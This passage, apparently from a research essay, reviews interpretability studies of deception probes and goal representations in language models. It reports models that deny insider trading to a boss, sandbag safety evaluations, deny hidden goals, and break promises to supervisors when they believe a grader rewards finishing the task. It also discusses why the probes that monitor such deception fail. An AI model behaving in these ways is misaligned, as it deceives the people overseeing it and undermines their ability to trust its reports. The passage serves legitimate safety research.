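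The probe worked well on much more complicated conversations. In one test, a model playing a trading bot could act on an illegal tip and then deny it to its boss. In another, a model deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets of both kinds.

This result is impressive because nobody deceives anyone in the training examples. But as with honesty directions made from instructions, the labels record only what was in the prompt, so the probe may have learned to detect deceitful characters, or text in which deceit is a theme. A story about insider trading would contain both.

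Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a second probe on role-play, in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The labels depend on the reply, but the model is still playing a role on request.

### Honest replies that look deceptive

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested both probes on replies from Llama 3.3 70B that contained falsehoods or other signs of deception but weren't meant to fool anybody, so every reply that a probe flagged was a false positive. In one test, the user proposed a game of "wrong answers only", and the model replied that the Eiffel Tower was a trellis for flamenco-dancing vines. In another, the model played an actor rehearsing the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week."

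| Type of reply | Instruction probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactuals, reciting a line | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Playing a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Playing an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | Under 36% | Under 36% |

The high rates are strong evidence that neither probe detects an intention to deceive, but the low rates don't show that the probes can recognise harmless falsehoods, because they may have other causes. In the sample alien reply, the alien correctly says that Russia is the largest country on Earth. The sample paraphrase begins and ends with the assistant's own comments, so averaging the probe's score over the whole reply may have diluted the effect of the lie. The translations were into Spanish, while the probes were trained on English statements.

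von Klinski and colleagues ran a larger test with eight earlier probes. They wrote prompts for 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter, and about 100 yes-or-no questions for each. Three models answered every question once as the character and once as an ordinary assistant, giving 8,916 replies. The researchers counted the characters' answers as lies because they contradicted what the models said as assistants.

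In Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes separated true answers from false ones well. But every false answer came after a character prompt and every true one after an ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore inserted both answers after the character prompt. They also built a test in which only the false answer followed an instruction. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to compare "(13)" with "[11]". The table gives the probes' AUROC (guessing scores 0.5).

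| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | False answer follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill's role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

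The last column suggests that the earlier probes partly detect whether a reply does what the prompt asked. The only earlier probe that scored above 0.5 on this test ranked the original replies the wrong way round, with an AUROC of 0.196.

This would also explain a case that Natarajan and colleagues describe. A prompt instructed the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and play down damaging information if necessary. When a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two fatal crashes, the model answered truthfully, but an instruction probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

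No probe could do well on both Gupta and colleagues' test and von Klinski and colleagues', because Gupta and colleagues label a medieval peasant's false beliefs as honest, while von Klinski and colleagues label a medieval physician's as lies. By our definition, the "honest" label is right if the user asked for the character and knows what to expect. Von Klinski and colleagues reply that false content can harm users whatever the model's reason for producing it. That harm is a good reason to monitor falsehoods, especially when a company has set up a character without telling its users, but it doesn't make the replies deceptive.

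Their new probe is a better truth probe rather than a better deception probe. Its training data included prompts with instructions to give wrong answers, and it learned to classify those answers as false. We should therefore expect it to flag the answers in a game of "wrong answers only" too.

### One direction or several?

Perhaps these probes fail because deception takes many forms, each with its own direction. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery, and trained a probe on each in Gemma 2 9B. Across ten datasets, the original instruction probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe they could choose in advance reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

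That last figure is inflated, because the best of 16 probes will usually beat the original partly by luck. To check for this, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested all 16 on the other half. The same probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing, so the differences between probes are partly real. They also generated new conversations for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the original for 12 of the 16 types but was among the three best for only eight.

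There are probably fewer directions than types of deception. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. Most of the other probes fell into two looser groups, and the probe for counterfeiting belonged to no group.

Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect the intention to deceive. But because the probes were trained to tell two instructions apart, we would expect the instructions to matter most even if the probes detected types of instruction or types of character instead.

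Deception that nobody asked for is a better test of whether a probe has found an intention. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B a fact and then asked a question about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive. Others only gave it a reason to deceive, and another model judged whether it had done so by making something up (fabrication) or leaving something out (omission).

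Luikham made difference-in-means vectors for instructed and spontaneous deception from the activations during the replies. The cosine between the two vectors was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random vectors. Two vectors would have a cosine of 0.5 if each were the sum of a shared part and a separate part, with all three parts equally long and at right angles to one another. So the two kinds of deception may well have something in common but also differ a good deal.

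Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified 98% of instructed cases correctly. Probes trained on instructed deception did worse on spontaneous cases, with a best accuracy of 89%. When the task also required identifying the type of deception, they correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. Researchers who want to catch spontaneous deception should therefore be wary of training probes only on instructed deception, even though it is much easier to produce.

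The best steering vectors, by contrast, came from the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. The table shows the average deception scores, from 0 to 100, on prompts that didn't ask for deception.

| Steering | Fabrication | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 49.7 |
| Away from instructed deception | 1.3 | 17.4 |
| Away from spontaneous deception | 3.6 | 14.0 |
| Towards instructed deception | 84.8 | 75.5 |
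| Towards spontaneous deception | 45.9 | 87.8 |

Luikham concludes that vectors from instructed deception generally steer better than vectors from spontaneous deception, though on these prompts that holds only for fabrication. Random vectors made 35% of the model's few spontaneous fabrications honest, compared with 97% for the instructed vector and 86% for the spontaneous one.

The last token of the prompt was the best place to make a steering vector, but a probe on that token's activations could hardly predict whether the model would deceive spontaneously (53% accuracy). The instructed and spontaneous vectors from this token both reduced deception, even though they were nearly perpendicular at the layer where Luikham compared them (cosines of 0.05 and 0.01). Luikham steered at somewhat earlier layers, where the angles may differ.

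Even a good probe for spontaneous deception may only detect something in the text. Luikham's prompts stated the truth, so anyone reading the whole conversation could see when a reply contradicted it. *AgentDecept* (2026) fed records of an AI agent built on Gemini into a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on the second model's activations. A probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979, although GLM-4.7-Flash was only processing the records. The probe may have found a representation that something is deceptive, but it can't have found GLM-4.7-Flash's own intention to deceive.

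### The same denial, true or false

Researchers can rule out clues in the text by comparing lies and honest replies that use exactly the same words. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) did this with the sentence "I do not know the answer," which models in an existing benchmark gave as a reply to questions about hazardous subjects. The reply was a lie when the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer, and honest when it hadn't.

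Al Zami and colleagues looked for two simpler directions instead of a single deception direction. They made a persona direction by having each model play deceptive and honest characters, then subtracting the average activation for the honest characters from the average for the deceptive ones. The deceptive characters included a spin doctor and an expert who pretends to know nothing. They made a knowledge direction using 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denials after every question so that the two groups wouldn't differ in the wording of the reply.

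The table gives each direction's AUROC for separating lies from honest denials with the same wording. The last column gives the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded. This score is well above 0.5 because many directions happen to separate the questions answered with lies from those answered with honest denials.

| Model | Knowledge direction | Best persona direction | Random directions |
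|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.550 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.624 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction did better than the random ones in Llama and Mistral, and narrowly better in Qwen. It did not do better in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The persona directions mostly responded to the wording of a denial. One of them flagged 88% of the lies in Llama, but also 95% of the honest denials.

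These results are consistent with a direction for what the model knows, but they don't prove that it is one. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the direction could be tracking something about the questions. Also, the direction was fitted to separate things that nobody could know from known answers, and none of the honest denials were about things that nobody could know.

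Hollinsworth and colleagues kept both the question and the answer the same by comparing different models. They used versions of one model that had been trained to pursue hidden goals, such as inventing citations, and to deny having them. Two versions could both deny the same goal, one falsely and the other truthfully. For one such pair, a probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. It scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight hidden goals, and 0.81 and 0.83 on two others.

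It scored only 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, but 0.93 after an example of the behaviour appeared in the conversation. The model may not have represented itself as having this goal until the example appeared. Cooney also warns that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they supposedly contradict.

Another model had a hidden goal of promoting a fictional company, Bird Labs, which it recommended to business customers but not to free users. When the model denied having this goal, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. A simpler reading is that the denial is true of the conversation with the free user, though false of the model in general.

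This probe is a small neural network that combines activations from many tokens and six layers, so its success doesn't show that the model represents lying along a single direction. The probe, rather than the model, could be combining the model's knowledge with its statements. There is better evidence that the model can combine them too. When the researchers asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?", the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated lies from honest denials about as well as the probe did, with a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models.

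### Should deception be a compound?

Our definition combines belief, assertion and intention, so we might expect a model to represent deception by combining simpler representations. Al Zami and colleagues tried adding the knowledge and persona readings. In Llama, the sum had an average AUROC of 0.906 over five sets of lies, compared with 0.899 for the persona direction alone, a difference within the margin of error. The sum did clearly better on the identical denials, as expected, because the persona direction did poorly there.

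The definition doesn't predict this sum. Suppose the knowledge reading k is 1 when the model knows the answer and 0 when it doesn't, and the persona reading p is 1 for a deceptive manner and 0 for an honest one. A cut-off of 1.5 on k + p correctly flags a model that knows the answer and pretends not to. But a model that doesn't know the answer and pretends it does has k = 0 and p = 1, so its sum is only 1 and the cut-off misses the lie. Real readings also vary in strength, so an honest but evasive-sounding reply could have k = 0 and p = 1.8 and be wrongly flagged.

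Lying about knowledge depends on whether the model's reply matches its knowledge. In the test with identical denials, the reply is always the same, so a probe only has to detect the knowledge. When the replies also vary, the probe has to detect the mismatch. As in the earlier example of the insincere supplier, a weighted sum of reply and knowledge can't do this, but a layer could compute the mismatch and store it along one direction. Finding the reply and the knowledge separately therefore doesn't rule out a direction for the mismatch.

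Researchers could look for a deception direction using equal numbers of four kinds of cases, in which the model either knows the answer or doesn't, and either claims to know it or denies knowing it. If a linear probe at some layer could detect whether the model's claim matched its knowledge in all four, the model would probably have computed the mismatch by that layer. The probe's direction would still be one for lying about knowledge, not for deception, because nothing in it concerns the listener.

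### What has the instruction probe found?

We can now apply each account of content to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction probe, which detects denials of insider trading but also flags sarcasm.

If reading and steering are enough, the evidence so far suggests that the probe hasn't found the concept of deception. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on similar instructions and used its direction to steer Llama in 27 scenarios where the model had a reason to hide a fact. The average disclosure score, from 0 to 1, changed by only 0.09, which was within the margin of error. Their persona direction lowered the score from 0.48 to 0.20. A difference-in-means vector from the same instructions might steer much better than the probe, as Marks and Tegmark found for truth. If it did, anyone who thinks reading and steering are enough would have to accept that vector as the concept, even if it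 only made the model play a more secretive character. When Al Zami and colleagues steered with their persona direction, Llama's answers did take on the manner of that direction's deceptive characters.

On an informational account, we would compare how much information the probe's readings carry about deception with how much they carry about its correlates. The training labels, Gupta and colleagues' false positives and the test with square brackets all suggest that the readings carry more information about the correlates, such as the type of character in the prompt or whether the reply follows instructions. But the similar probe in Al Zami and colleagues' study scored 0.779 on the identical denials, so it doesn't respond only to the wording of the reply. The conclusion could change if researchers independently varied the character, the instruction, the truth of the reply and the attempt to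 mislead, and found that the readings carried the most information about the attempt to mislead.

The selection view requires evidence about training that nobody has collected for this probe. Researchers could ablate the probe's direction in versions of the model saved during training and check what gets worse. If the model only became worse at predicting stories about liars, training probably kept the direction because it helped the model recognise deceit in other people's writing. If the model became worse at keeping its own false stories consistent, and training had rewarded that consistency, the case that the direction represents the model's own deception would be much stronger.

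A use-based account would require later layers to rely on the reading at its normal strength. Suppose a model tells a user that its program passed a test when the program actually failed, and the user asks for the test log. Researchers could replace the reading with one from a conversation in which the program really passed, while keeping the whole activation within its normal range. If the model now offers the log instead of making an excuse, it was using the reading to keep up the deception. If nothing changes, and no second mechanism explains why, the probe has found information that the model doesn't use for this purpose.

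Conceptual-role accounts require the direction to support inferences about the listener. Suppose a character in a story phones a friend from a leaking tent and says sarcastically, "The campsite is wonderful." The model should normally predict that the friend will laugh or sympathise. If the direction represents deception, adding it at the sarcastic remark should make the model predict instead that the friend will believe the remark and perhaps book the same campsite. There is no particular reason to expect this change from a direction for sarcasm, falsehood or villains.

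On the purpose-relative view, the probe may be good enough for monitoring a trading bot, whose honest replies are rarely sarcastic, but useless for an app that writes fiction. AUROC can't show whether the probe is good enough for a given use, because it doesn't depend on any one cut-off. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 56.8% of the deceptive records at a cut-off that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at one that flagged 1%. Al Zami and colleagues' instruction probe separated 139 lies about what the model knew from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.936, yet flagged none of the lies at a cut-off that allowed 1% false alarms on ordinary requests. Testing the probe on the bot's real conversations, at the cut-off the company intends to use, could change the verdict either way.

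An interpretivist would first ask whether the trading bot was deceiving its boss. Researchers could test this by letting the bot learn that the boss has already seen the messages containing the illegal tip. If the bot was trying to keep the boss from finding out, it should now drop its denial or change it to fit what the boss knows. If it repeats the same denial, it may have been following a script, and the probe's success on insider trading would be little evidence that the probe can detect deception.

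## What it would take to represent a goal

A model that deceives a user has the goal of making the user believe something. Researchers would like to find such goals inside a model before it acts on them, but goals are harder to find than properties of a text. Researchers can sort passages roughly correctly by whether somebody in them is afraid, but to sort a model's activations by its goal, they would already need to know the goal.

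### One list, two uses

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, compares two uses of a list. If an inventory of a shopping bag includes eggs but the bag has none, the list is wrong. If it is a shopping list, the missing eggs don't make it wrong, and the shopper still has to buy them. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit", which is unrelated to directions in activation space. According to PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, beliefs function to match the world, while desires function to make the world match them. We call an internal state belief-like if it has the first function and goal-like if it has the second.

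Both lists contain the word "eggs", so we can't tell from the word which kind of list it is on. Likewise, when a model reads a novel about a miser, one probe may detect money and another may detect that the miser wants money, but neither result shows that the model wants money.

Interventions can be just as ambiguous. Suppose a thermostat stores the current temperature, c, and the setting, g, and heats the room whenever g − c is above zero. With g at 70 degrees, the room settles at 70. If we add 10 to g, the room settles at 80. It also settles at 80 if we instead subtract 10 from c, because the thermostat then registers 70 when the room is at 80. The first change gives the thermostat a new goal and the second gives it a false belief, but the heating behaves the same way. To tell them apart, we need something else that depends on c, such as a display of the current temperature, which would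 read 80 after the first change and 70 after the second.

### Concepts without attitudes

Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that interpretability researchers should look for propositional attitudes as well as concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, it might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a model that represents members of some group being denied loans might believe that this happens, have it as a goal, or merely suppose it to work out what would follow. Chalmers uses "attitude" broadly enough that even a thermostat can have a goal, which avoids the argument about whether AI systems have minds.

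The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers reviews four existing methods and finds that none comes close to producing such a log:

| Method | What it offers | Limits |
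|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, which finds the layers that matter for completing a stated fact | Evidence of where a model stores the fact | Handles one fact at a time, depends on wording, and so far applies only to beliefs |
| Probes | Whether the model represents a given proposition as true | Need the right answers in advance, with no obvious extension to goals |
| Sparse autoencoders | Millions of features, found without labels | Mostly find concepts, with no clear sign of features for goals |
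| Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers | Full sentences, which may state goals | Often inaccurate or incomplete, and available only for models that reason this way |

Researchers have made some progress in moving from detecting concepts to detecting propositions. For example, Feng and colleagues combined probes for names and countries with a probe that detects which name belongs with which country, so they could read from a model's activations that Greg lives in Italy. Chalmers describes no comparable method for telling whether a model believes a proposition or wants it to be true.

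Newer tools come closer to an open-ended log. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. In some tests, the oracle had to recover secret words from models trained to hide them. We could ask an oracle what goal another model has, but the oracle's training includes questions about that model's system prompt, so it might report a goal mentioned in the prompt rather than one the model has. If the oracle reports no goal, that is also weak evidence that the model has none. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and studies concepts that fine-tuned oracles fail to report.

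### Four tests for a goal

Chalmers suggests a starting point for testing whether a system has a goal: a system wants an outcome, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar theory as the most widely held account of desire. On this theory, a person wants tea if they are disposed to get themselves some. Pleasant feelings and frequent thoughts about tea may accompany the desire, but they aren't part of it. So a vector that only made a model write fondly about tea would not give the model a desire for tea.

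Suppose an AI agent is arranging a trip to Lisbon, and we think that some internal state represents this goal. We can test the state in four ways:

- **Target:** if we change the state so that it represents Oslo, the agent should start arranging a trip to Oslo.
- **Means:** if the trains are full, the agent should look for a flight or a bus to the same city.
- **Beliefs:** if the agent comes to believe that a booking site is fake, it should stop using the site, even if the site is real.
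- **Persistence:** the state should still guide the agent after an interruption or a change of subject.

The test of means is Ward's requirement that a state be able to produce the same outcome through different behaviours. The target test needs a check like the thermostat's display, because the agent would also arrange a trip to Oslo if we had changed only its belief about where the user's meeting is. We should ask it where the meeting is. If it answers Lisbon but still books Oslo, we are more likely to have changed its goal.

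Persistence is a matter of degree, since people have some goals that last only as long as a game of chess. It is also easy to fake by steering, because if researchers add a vector at every token, the effect lasts as long as they keep adding it. A better test is to add the vector only at the start and see whether the agent still pursues the goal an hour later.

A vector can make a model sound as if it has a goal and still fail all four tests. Suppose a model plays a traveller in a text game who can take one road to a gold mine or another to a salt lake. It normally mentions gold twice in a thousand words and takes the road to the mine half the time. Adding a "gold" vector raises this to twenty mentions, but the traveller still takes that road half the time. Replacing the vector with one for salt changes what the traveller talks about but not the route. When a landslide blocks the road to the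 mine, the traveller doesn't look for another way there, and being told that the mine is empty doesn't change which road it picks. The extra mentions of gold stop when the researchers stop adding the vector.

### Moving the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to edit a goal, in a small network that moves through mazes to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the network sometimes went towards the corner anyway.

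A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Eleven of these channels were active where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze and looked at the network's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. This move changed in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. In another experiment, they set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The network often went to the corresponding place rather than to the real cheese, although this worked less well for places far from its usual route to the corner.

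This result does well on the tests of target and means, because the network found its way to the new place through different mazes. Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal. But the edit might have given the network a false belief about where the cheese was. Someone who wants cheese and wrongly believes it is by the door will also go to the door. On this reading, the channels represent the cheese's location, and the goal-like part of the network is whatever makes the network go to that location.

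Another of their experiments favours this reading. They made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, often as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the vector had no effect. If the vector had represented how much the network wanted cheese, we would expect adding it to make the network seek cheese more often. There was room for an increase, since the network failed to reach the cheese in 28.6% of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. If the vector instead represented that cheese was present, adding it would only duplicate information the network already had.

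### Traits and moods

Persona vectors might also represent goals in language models. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Chen and colleagues developed a way to make a difference-in-means vector for a character trait using only a description of the trait. Researchers can use the vector to monitor or suppress the trait.

But a trait is not a goal. Chalmers makes a related point about an SAE feature for sycophancy, arguing that a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, let alone the goal of being sycophantic. "Evil" also doesn't name a specific outcome. An evil person may want money, revenge or political office, so it isn't clear what we would change in the target test. A persona vector may still affect which goals a model pursues.

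The "evil" vector in Qwen2.5 7B may not be specific to evil. Steering with it produced answers that a judging model gave an average evil score of 93 out of 100. Answers prompted to be full of dread but not evil projected onto the vector about as strongly, yet their average evil score was only 19. The vector may therefore respond largely to a gloomy way of writing, and someone planning to poison a well might not write that way.

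### A direction for what a model prefers

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a direction that comes closer to representing a goal. They repeatedly gave Gemma 3 27B two tasks and let it choose one to do. From these choices they calculated a preference score for each task, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87.

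A probe could do this without detecting a preference. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* points out that if the model prefers maths problems, the probe might detect only that a task is a maths problem. Readings from a direction for preference should change with the model's preferences. To test this, Gilg and colleagues added sentences such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt. On tasks about the topics mentioned in these sentences, changes in the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the model's choices.

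They also compared the readings for harmful and harmless replies. The harmful replies normally scored 4.52 lower, but they scored 1.15 higher when a prompt gave the model an evil persona. With a probe trained on a separate model's encoding of the same text, the difference shifted in the same direction, from −3.23 to −1.01, but the harmful replies still scored lower. So the text may explain part of the change, but it doesn't seem to explain the reversal.

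Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other. Going from strong negative to strong positive steering raised the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to 99%. Random vectors had no effect. But the same method produced no comparable effect in Qwen 3.5 122B, even though the probe predicted that model's preferences better than it predicted Gemma's. Several perpendicular probes could also track preferences, so Gilg and colleagues don't claim to have found the only such direction.

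This direction may represent part of what Chalmers finds missing, because it seems to indicate the model's attitude to a task rather than the task's content. The direction is the same for a poem as for a spreadsheet, and the tokens where researchers add it determine which task the model favours. A goal would need both an attitude and a content, so we shouldn't expect to find all of it in one direction.

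The probe also distinguished true statements from false ones, so it may track approval in general, which is broader than preference. And choosing between two tasks is only a very brief instance of pursuing a goal. To apply the test of means, researchers could steer Gemma towards a task that needs a missing file and see whether it looks for the file or gives up.

### A map with a goal on it

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied longer sequences of actions. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move step by step through a grid to a goal square. The prompt showed the whole grid as text. A small neural network trained on the model's activations identified the contents of each square correctly about 70% of the time, compared with only 39% for a linear probe. The decoded maps were imprecise,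 but the most likely goal position on them was on average less than two steps from the actual goal.

The decoded maps helped explain some of the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average would have been right on the decoded map. The test of beliefs requires this kind of evidence, because a wrong turn can be a sensible step towards a goal for someone with a bad map. But a wrong move on one map will sometimes be right on another by chance, so it would help to know how often the same moves were right on maps decoded from other grids. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the decoded maps.

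Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model treated a key as a means to an end. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. An agent that uses a key only to open a door should ignore the key when there is no door. The model mostly did, but perhaps it sometimes picked up the key because keys are usually worth collecting in games.

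As in the maze network, the probes found the goal's location. The model had been prompted to go there, and a model that only described the grid might represent the square's position equally well. When Arghal and colleagues changed the activations at a single layer to move the goal, the model's behaviour didn't change. They had to change all the layers at once to affect it, which makes it hard to say that any one state represented the goal.

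### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can also test for a goal without looking for a direction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies whether models aim for high scores from their grader, the automated process that evaluates their answers in training. A model with that aim and a model that aims to do what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed the grader rewarded.

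The researchers taught models the grader's preference by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. Stating the preference in a prompt instead might have led a model to recognise that it was being tested. The documents described what various people and institutions preferred but didn't show any AI acting on these preferences, so the models couldn't just copy the behaviour.

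At first the researchers changed a model's beliefs about one party at a time, but a change in behaviour didn't show whom the model was trying to please. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leaders, read that EU law favoured a certain style of code. It adopted the style because it concluded that the leaders would want to follow EU law. The researchers solved this problem by fine-tuning two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style and the leaders another, and the second copy learned the reverse.

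Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column gives the difference in log-odds, calculated from the rounded percentages.

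| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leaders want honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A model whose choices depended only on what the leaders wanted would have broken its promise more often in the second condition, making the difference negative. In coding tests about style, such as which quotation marks to use, models also chose the style the grader favored more often as training went on, though the increase was clearer in some tests than in others. Their choices between users, leaders and EU law changed comparatively little, so the later models weren't simply more responsive to everything in the documents.

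The method also gave mostly correct results on models with known aims. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please the grader, the leaders and users, and usually identified whom each model was trained to please. However, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tasks when other researchers trained it. Reversing the beliefs changed how often this version used the grader's preferred style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

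In these results, models do well on the tests of means and beliefs. The same model will keep a promise or break it, depending on which it believes the grader rewards. A vector for dishonesty might make the model break promises in both cases, but it wouldn't explain why the model keeps them when it believes the grader rewards that. Højmark and colleagues didn't test persistence, and most of their tasks were short.

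### Behaviour or directions?

Such an experiment is better evidence about whether a model has a goal than any of the directions above. On the action-based theory, if a model reliably does whatever it believes will please the grader, it wants to please the grader, wherever that goal is stored. An interpretivist could agree. The experiment also shows how behaviour changes with beliefs, which neither a probe nor a steering vector shows by itself.

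The method has weaknesses. Fine-tuning may change more than the intended beliefs. A model that fails to recall the documents during a task will seem not to care about the grader's approval, even if it does, and a more capable model might notice that someone has tampered with its beliefs. Højmark and colleagues also leave open whether the models want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to their weights. Teaching a model that its scores no longer affect its training might distinguish these motives, because the model should then stop trying to please the grader only if it wanted approval as a means to such an end.

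Directions are still useful for locating a goal in a model and for monitoring, since nobody can fine-tune a model before every conversation. Højmark and colleagues mention a result from Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which steering against the model's representation of its grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The steering might have weakened the model's goal of satisfying the grader, or it might have disrupted the model's information about what the grader rewards.

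Researchers could settle this by combining the two methods. They could ablate a candidate direction in both late copies of o3 while keeping the activations within their normal range. Suppose the difference of 4.2 then fell to nearly zero. If the copies could still describe what the grader rewards and still finish the task when the tool wasn't forbidden, the direction would probably be part of what gives them the goal of pleasing the grader. If they could no longer describe this, the ablation would have removed a belief.
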